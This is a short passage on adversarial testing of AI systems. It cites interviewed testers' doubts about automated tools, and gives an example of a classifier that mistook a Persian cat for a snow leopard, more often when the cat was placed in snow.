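For the rest, testers need people or an adversarial search. Many professionals already work this way. Of 15 testers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. People can also improve on what a program finds. Wiles and colleagues' automated search found that their classifier sometimes mistook the Persian cat for a snow leopard against a green background. When they put the cat in snow instead, the classifier made this mistake five times as often. To save money, a tester can show people the failures already found and pay them only for new kinds.
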